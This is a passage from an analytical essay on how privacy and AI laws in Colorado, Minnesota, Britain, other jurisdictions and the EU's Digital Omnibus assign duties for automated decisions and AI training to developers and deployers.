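There was also a plausible argument for narrowing the definition. Francis and Gluck (2025) point out in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* that a test based on "facilitating" decisions could have covered ordinary calculators and spreadsheets. But the list of excluded tools solves much of that problem. They also note that California's employment discrimination rules on automated systems apply even when a human makes the final decision, so the state has not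 treated a wider test as unworkable.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado went further than California in 2024, when it passed a general AI Act that explicitly placed duties on developers. According to Baker Botts, the Act required both developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A developer would have had to take care over how its system might affect people, as well as document it for customers.

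Colorado's AI act never took effect. Lowenstein reports that the legislature delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and that the state's attorney general later said he would not enforce it that summer. By then Elon Musk's AI company, x.AI, had challenged the act in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

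Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws among the concerns that led Colorado to replace its Act. An executive order of December 2025 specifically criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not itself repeal them. The replacement is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's lawsuit could delay it.

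The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains, and Goodwin adds that it also drops the requirement for impact assessments. The developer's duty to inform customers survived. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses
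- the categories of data used to train it, including personal data, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks
- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a human review its results
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers

The developer must also tell deployers within a reasonable time about material updates, including changes to a model's parameters that are likely to affect its results. A bank that uses a hosted model would therefore learn of changes that could affect its applicants' scores. The developer may withhold trade secrets, but it must say so if it leaves out information that the deployer needs for its notices.

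Colorado's law covers more decisions than California's regulations. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The law still applies when a loan officer seriously weighs a score before deciding. It also covers insurance and essential government services.

Under Colorado's law, the bank must also tell a refused loan applicant, within 30 days, what part the system played and how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for human review, but the bank has to provide a review only so far as it is "commercially reasonable". The bank can use the same notice to satisfy federal credit law and Colorado's law if it contains what both require.

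In this example, the vendor that sells the bank a score is a developer under the law. The company that trained the underlying language model is a developer only if it designed, marketed or contracted for its model to be part of such a system. It is not a developer if it had no actual knowledge that another company built its model into the system. A further exemption covers chatbots that give people information, if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. A company that trains general models can therefore stay outside most of the law by choosing its marketing and terms carefully.

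The law also sets out who is liable for discrimination. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and a court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Contract terms that shift either company's liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other are void, with an exception that protects a developer whose customer misused the system. For example, a large developer could not use its standard contract to make a small bank pay for the developer's own discriminatory acts.

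Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform, and must usually allow 60 days to fix a violation before suing, though that requirement expires in 2030. The law set aside $46,190 for its first year, on the assumption that the attorney general's department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is not much for checking the documents of every developer and deployer in the state.

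### Minnesota's right to question a result

Minnesota's general privacy law, in force since 31 July 2025, places its duties on controllers. It gives people a more useful explanation than California's law does. A person can question the result of profiling that led to a legal or similarly significant decision. The controller must give the reason for the result and, if feasible, say what the person could have done to get a different result and what they could do in future. The person can also review the data used, have mistakes corrected and the decision reconsidered.

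Minnesota thus requires, where feasible, something close to the counterfactual explanation that the EU Court of Justice only suggested. The right also covers profiling "in furtherance of" a decision, so it seems to apply even when a human takes part in the decision.

A controller that bought its model may have to rerun it with altered facts to answer such a question. The statute requires a processor to help, but it places no duty on a developer that only delivered the model as a file. Like a bank in Europe, the controller therefore needs a contract that gives it the right to test the model.

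The law also leaves out many of the people who would most want to use the right, because it exempts most banks and does not protect people acting as employees or job applicants. A tenant whom a landlord rejected because of a profile would have a better claim.

### Britain after the 2025 reform

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version's rule on automated decisions, Article 22, with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026.

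The general restriction now applies only to significant decisions that use sensitive data. A company can make other solely automated decisions on almost any legal ground, including legitimate interest, if it provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

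A British bank that uses software to refuse loans probably gains little from this change, because it could already use the contract exception and had to provide similar safeguards. The change matters more to an organisation that has no contract with the person, such as a company that screens people for fraud. Such an organisation can now rely on legitimate interest where it previously needed consent or a specific law.

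The act puts all these duties on the controller and none on developers. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has more scope to cover developers through its interpretation of who is a controller. In its 2024 work on generative AI, it suggested that a developer and a business using its hosted model may often be joint controllers, because the developer makes choices about the processing that the business cannot influence. In June 2025 it promised new guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice on AI. Such guidance could give developers that host their models more responsibility for automated decisions.

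### Five other laws

All the laws in the table place their main duties on the organisation that uses the data. "Upstream duty" refers to the provision named in the first column, and the last column includes actions under other parts of the same privacy law.

| Law | Right given | Who owes it | Upstream duty | Action against a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Article 37-2 of the privacy act (2024) | Refuse a fully automated decision with a major effect, with exceptions, or demand an explanation or review | Controller | None | Scatter Lab fined about 103 million won in 2021 for training a chatbot on private messages |
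| Brazil, Article 20 of the general data protection law | Have a solely automated decision reviewed, and learn the criteria, subject to trade secrets | Controller | None, but the regulator may audit for discrimination if the controller claims secrecy | Meta ordered to stop AI training on users' data in July 2024; the regulator lifted the order in August after Meta agreed to changes |
| China, Article 24 of the personal information law (2021) | Demand an explanation of a decision with a major effect, and refuse one made only by machine | Organisation that decides how to handle the data | None; separate rules on generative AI cover training data | No well-known case under Article 24 |
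| Quebec, section 12.1 of the private-sector privacy act (2023) | Be told of any exclusively automated decision, learn the main reasons and factors on request, and comment to a member of staff | Enterprise making the decision | None | Clearview AI ordered in 2021 to stop collecting images and delete those it had |
| Australia, privacy principles 1.7 to 1.9 (from 10 December 2026) | Read in the privacy policy which kinds of significant decisions use computer programs, and which kinds of data | Organisation that arranges for the program | None | Clearview AI ordered in 2021 to stop collecting images and destroy those it had |

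Quebec's rule is unusually broad because it applies even when the decision is not significant. Australia's rule extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, so the duty applies even if a human gives final approval. But the Australian rule gives the individual no right to an explanation.

The regulators in the last column acted over the collection or use of people's data. As in Europe, none acted in response to a bad decision that a developer's model had produced about someone.

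### Binding a supplier without making it a controller

California and Colorado both require some companies to pass information down the supply chain without treating them as responsible for the customer's decision. California's requirement applies only to suppliers that are businesses under the CCPA, which usually means that they controlled the training data, but they need not control how the customer uses applicants' data. Colorado takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from the state's privacy act but defines "developer" by what a company makes and sells, so a vendor that delivers a model as a file and never sees an applicant's details still has to document the model.

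A similar provision in the GDPR would help a savings bank more than a finding that its vendor was a joint controller. The bank needs test results and notice of updates, which the vendor can supply without receiving requests from borrowers it has never dealt with. The provision would also avoid the problem in SCHUFA, where a supplier's duties depended on how strongly its customers relied on the score. California has partly recreated that problem by tying the supplier's duty to the absence of human involvement, while Colorado has reduced it by basing the duty mainly on how the developer marketed the product.

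Neither design requires a developer to find out how its model treats people. Colorado's first law came closest, because a developer could hardly avoid discrimination without testing for it. Under the replacement, a developer that has run no tests can truthfully report that it knows of no limitations, while a competitor that tests carefully has more to disclose. A legislature could correct this by listing the tests a developer must run for each intended use, such as comparing error rates between groups of applicants.

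A vendor may also have little information to pass on. If a general developer forbids the use of its model for hiring and a vendor builds a hiring product on it anyway, Colorado law treats the vendor as the developer. That is fair to the general developer, but the vendor has to describe the training data only "to the extent known", and it may know only what the general developer has published.

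## Whether the GDPR should be rewritten for AI

The EU's own plan to amend the GDPR would do little to give suppliers duties like those in California and Colorado. The European Commission published it on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus and presented it as a simplification. It would ease several of controllers' duties and add the GDPR's first mention of AI.

The plan becomes law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text. In the Council, the government holding the six-month presidency drafts compromises until enough other governments accept one. Cyprus had circulated four compromise drafts by June 2026. Ireland took over the presidency in July, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced agreement on a negotiating mandate on 21 October.

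### Automated decisions

The Commission wanted Article 22 to list the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of prohibiting them with exceptions. The permitted cases would have stayed the same. But courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and companies could have argued that the "prohibition in principle" in the SCHUFA ruling no longer held.

The Commission also wanted to loosen the contract exception. Under the regulators' guidelines, a company cannot rely on this exception if a less intrusive method, such as a human decision, would work as well. The Commission's text would have let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even where a human could make it.

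The presidency's first draft left the structure of Article 22 unchanged, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The April draft kept that structure and moved the point about contracts to recital 38. The May version, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), adds to the recital that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive one. This test compares automated methods only with each other, not with a human decision.

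The Austrian energy company qualified for the exception because it had too many applications to check by hand. With the recital in force, a lender with 40 applications a month could claim the same exception, even though one employee could easily read them all. A court might reject that claim, because Article 22 would still require the decision to be "necessary" for the contract and a recital cannot override an article. A refused applicant would keep the right to have a human look at the case afterwards.

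White's summary of the October mandate, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to Article 22, so the compromise may well have survived. The compromise would put no duty on developers, though it would probably expand the market for products that make decisions without human involvement.

### A legal ground for training

Developers that train models without people's consent already rely mostly on legitimate interest. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c to confirm that they can do so to develop and operate AI. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, a developer would still have had to show that it needed the data and pass the balancing test. It would also have had to limit the data it used, be open about the processing and give people an unconditional right to object.

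The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion on the Omnibus in February 2026. Agence Europe (2026) reports that they favoured the article if it came with safeguards. The Council presidency dropped the article in April. Without it, developers would have kept the legal ground they were already using, although Agence Europe's headline was *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

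In its April note, the Council of the EU argued that the article added nothing, since data protection authorities had already accepted legitimate interest for AI. It also made three objections of principle and practice:

- An article about a single technology would break with the GDPR's technological neutrality.
- Naming one legal ground for AI would suggest that it ranks above the others, although controllers are supposed to work out which ground fits their case.
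- Developers might be technically unable to honour an unconditional right to object.

By May the presidency had put a weaker statement in a recital. Some governments wanted to add a list of safeguards for AI, but the presidency refused in June. It argued in a note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that most of the safeguards repeated existing duties and that AI-specific wording might prejudge how authorities carry out the balancing test.

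The clause returned to the articles under the Irish presidency. Max Schrems of noyb responded in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game". Governments were still divided in early October. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify any use of real data, and that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected on grounds of neutrality. Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark wanted more far-reaching changes to the package, and Germany pressed hardest for them.

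| | Commission, November 2025 | Presidency drafts, May and June 2026 | Council mandate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | Article 88c | Recital 33a | Article 88bis |
| Legitimate interest | Available for developing and operating AI, with a balancing test | "May be regarded" as the ground, where appropriate | Available for developing and operating AI, with a balancing test |
| Right to object | Unconditional | As in existing law | As in Article 21 |

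noyb thinks the mandate would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of decades-old chats by people who have never been an AI company's customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more cautiously. The new article refers to the existing ground in Article 6, and the balancing test is part of that ground.

Cornelißen's reading fits the structure of the law better. The clause would settle that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB and the Cologne court had already accepted. A developer that copied a support forum for people with a rare disease would still have to show that it needed those posts and that the members' rights did not outweigh its interest. But noyb's worry has some basis, because a judge balancing the two sides may give extra weight to an interest that legislators have singled out. The presidency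 had itself raised that risk in June.

The clause would not help the bank in the loan example automate its refusals, because legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 22.

The Council's version would give people a weaker right to object than the Commission's. The Commission's right is unconditional, so a developer would have to leave out the data of anyone who asks. The Council would rely on Article 21, under which the person has to give reasons connected with their own situation, and the developer can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override them. Many developers would probably still accept objections that give no reasons, as Meta did, because this helps them in the balancing test.

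According to Cornelißen, the mandate applies the right to object to AI processing on any legal ground. That would extend the right slightly, since Article 21 now covers only processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. For a developer that relies on legitimate interest, noyb is right that the mandate's reference to the right changes nothing. Even where the right applies, it is largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out.

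### Sensitive data left in a model

The Commission's proposal on sensitive data would make more difference to developers, who currently have no clear exception for the sensitive data in their training sets. The Cologne court did not apply the prohibition on processing such data in Meta's case, but another court might not follow its reasoning.

The Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or a model although the developer does not need them. The presidency narrowed it in April to "incidental and residual" data that the developer had not meant to process, and says this is in line with the joint opinion. Under the May draft, a developer would have to:

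- take measures to keep sensitive data out, throughout the model's development and use
- erase any that it finds
- if erasure is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as rebuilding the model, stop the data from influencing outputs or reaching anyone else
- document its assessment and be able to show that the measures work

The exception would not cover what users type into a finished system, or a developer that needs sensitive data for its purpose, for example to train a model that diagnoses illness. Cornelißen describes the same narrow exception and order of duties in an account of the October mandate.

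This would improve on the present law, which imposes a prohibition developers cannot fully obey and gives them no agreed way to deal with the prohibited data they fail to exclude. It would help developers that host their models more than those that publish the weights, since only a host can block an answer for every user. Publishing a model known to contain such data would seem to fall outside the exception, because it makes the data available to others.

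### Design duties for processors

The one proposal that would extend the GDPR's duties further up the supply chain came from national governments. The April draft added processors to Article 25, which requires data protection by design and currently binds only controllers. The presidency argued that controllers would find it easier to comply, and to agree contracts with their processors, if the processors had the duty too. The May draft limits this duty to the processor's own "processing offer and services" and leaves the controller solely responsible for deciding why and how to process the data.

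The change might require a developer that hosts a model for a bank to delete applicants' files soon after scoring them, unless the bank asked it to keep them, or to separate one customer's data from another's by default. If the developer failed to do so, a regulator could fine it directly instead of fining the bank for choosing a poor supplier. A savings bank could rely on this duty without negotiating for it.

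Unlike Colorado's law, Article 25 would still not cover a developer that supplies the same model as a file, or a vendor whose software runs entirely on the bank's computers, because neither processes data for the bank.

In June, the presidency's list of GDPR changes still included extending Article 25 to processors. White does not mention this change in the summary of the October mandate, which concentrates on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting. The June list also included a common EU template for DPIAs and a single list of high-risk processing to replace the 27 national ones, but no duty to give customers test results, whoever hosts the model. The template and single list would make it easier for a small bank to know which questions to answer, but it would still need the vendor for many of the answers.

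### Pseudonymised data

The Commission's most disputed proposal would have changed the definition of personal data. Information would not have counted as personal for a company that had no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person, even if the company might later pass it to someone who had such means. The Commission would also have gained the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain companies, as Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* explains.

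The Commission presented this as a clarification of the case law, under which, since the SRB ruling, data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The EDPB and the Supervisor opposed it in their joint opinion. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The presidency conceded in June that the change could relieve companies of various obligations, but thought it would make the scope of the law depend on each company's abilities and internal arrangements, which would be much harder for regulators to check.

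Governments kept the definition and dealt with the SRB ruling in a separate article, numbered 29a in the drafts and 25a in the mandate. Under this article, as Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. If the recipient passes the data to someone who can identify them, this again counts as processing personal data. Processors remain subject to the GDPR in every case. The EDPB, instead of the Commission, has to explain what pseudonymisation requires in practice.

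A developer that buys training data could benefit. For example, a retailer might sell it two million customer service chats with the customers' names replaced by codes, and keep the key. If the developer cannot tell who the customers are, it would need no legal ground for training on the chats and would not have to respond to customers' objections. It would lose this advantage if the chats still contained phone numbers or addresses, as they often do.

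The Council's new article helps less in deciding whether a trained model is personal data. Under the Commission's definition, a vendor that downloads a model could have argued that the weights are not personal data in its hands. The Council's article covers pseudonymised data, and few people would call a model trained on ordinary web pages pseudonymised data.

### Refusing access requests

A person who wants to know the logic of an automated decision has to make an access request under Article 15, so any new ground for refusing such requests also limits the right to an explanation. The GDPR already lets a controller refuse or charge for a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to extend this to requests made for purposes other than data protection. It also wanted to treat very broad requests as excessive and make it easier for controllers to prove that a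 request is excessive.

This would have harmed people who use access requests to gather evidence for a dispute. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reports a study by the European Trade Union Institute and notes that Uber's drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers. According to the study, the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. A trade union body has an interest in that conclusion, but the Amsterdam cases are good evidence for it, because the drivers asked for their data to challenge their pay rather than to pursue data protection for its own sake.

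The May draft replaced the test of purpose with a test of abuse, under which the controller would have to demonstrate abusive intention. Examples of abuse include provoking a refusal to claim compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Repeated requests would not automatically count as abusive. In June the presidency rejected a suggestion that "reasonable grounds to believe" in abuse should be enough, because that standard did not match the latest rulings of the Court of Justice.

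One example in that draft could still cause trouble, because it treats a request as excessive if the person intended it "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A bank facing a discrimination claim might say this of any applicant who asks how it calculated a score. The court should reject the argument, since seeking evidence is different from trying to disrupt the proceedings, but the applicant would have to wait for that ruling to get the explanation. Cornelißen writes that the October mandate would make refusals easier, but that it is unclear from the Council's press release how much easier.

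### The estimated savings and the missing assessment

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, puts the promised savings from the package at €5 billion by 2029. That is about €11 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents, spread over several years. The figure covers changes to the rules on privacy, cookies and AI together, so it does not show how much of the savings would come from the amendments on training or automated decisions. It also applies to the Commission's version, much of which the Council has since dropped or rewritten.

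An estimate of companies' savings leaves out what other people might lose, such as a driver's access to the data needed to challenge a suspension. A full impact assessment would normally compare the two, but the Commission did not do one. The presidency acknowledged in June that the lack of one had made the negotiations harder and that many governments had complained about it. noyb adds that there was no assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

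The Commission defends the amendments as targeted and mostly a clarification of existing law. That is fairly convincing for the clause on legitimate interest, at least on the cautious reading, but not for the new definition of personal data and the limits on access, which the Commission itself expected to relieve companies of real obligations. An amendment that only restates the law will save companies little beyond the cost of legal advice, so if it saves them a lot, somebody should have worked out who would lose out.

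Business groups and their lawyers complain instead that the reform changes too little. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026), an industry position paper, called even the Commission's version "largely an administrative clean-up". In June, Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* criticised the presidency's drafts for making no meaningful change to the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that much of the reform had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance, giving the EDPB more power.

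That last criticism has some force, since a promise of future guidance gives developers little certainty, especially if regulators disagree about it. The October mandate partly addresses this by putting the training clause back into the articles. But the clause still leaves the balancing test to each case, and most of the uncertainty comes from that test. On the evidence so far, the exception for incidental sensitive data has the strongest case, because it addresses a specific problem that developers cannot solve under the present rules. The case for limiting access is the weakest, since nobody has shown that abusive requests are enough of a burden to justify the risk to honest ones.

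### Where the proposal stands

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October mandate, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI clause. Both may be right, because the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report concern cookies, trade secrets and the missing impact assessment, not AI training. Germany had also held up a vote in late September to propose exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" processors of data. Ströbele Romero writes that observers thought the proposal unrealistic and that some of Germany's allies did not support it.

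Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. Its joint draft report of June 2026 largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft omits some issues because the political groups disagreed on them, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break*. Other members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

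The two members in charge of the file disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, says she will not compromise on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. She has also suggested including European data in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies would at least have to pay for the data.
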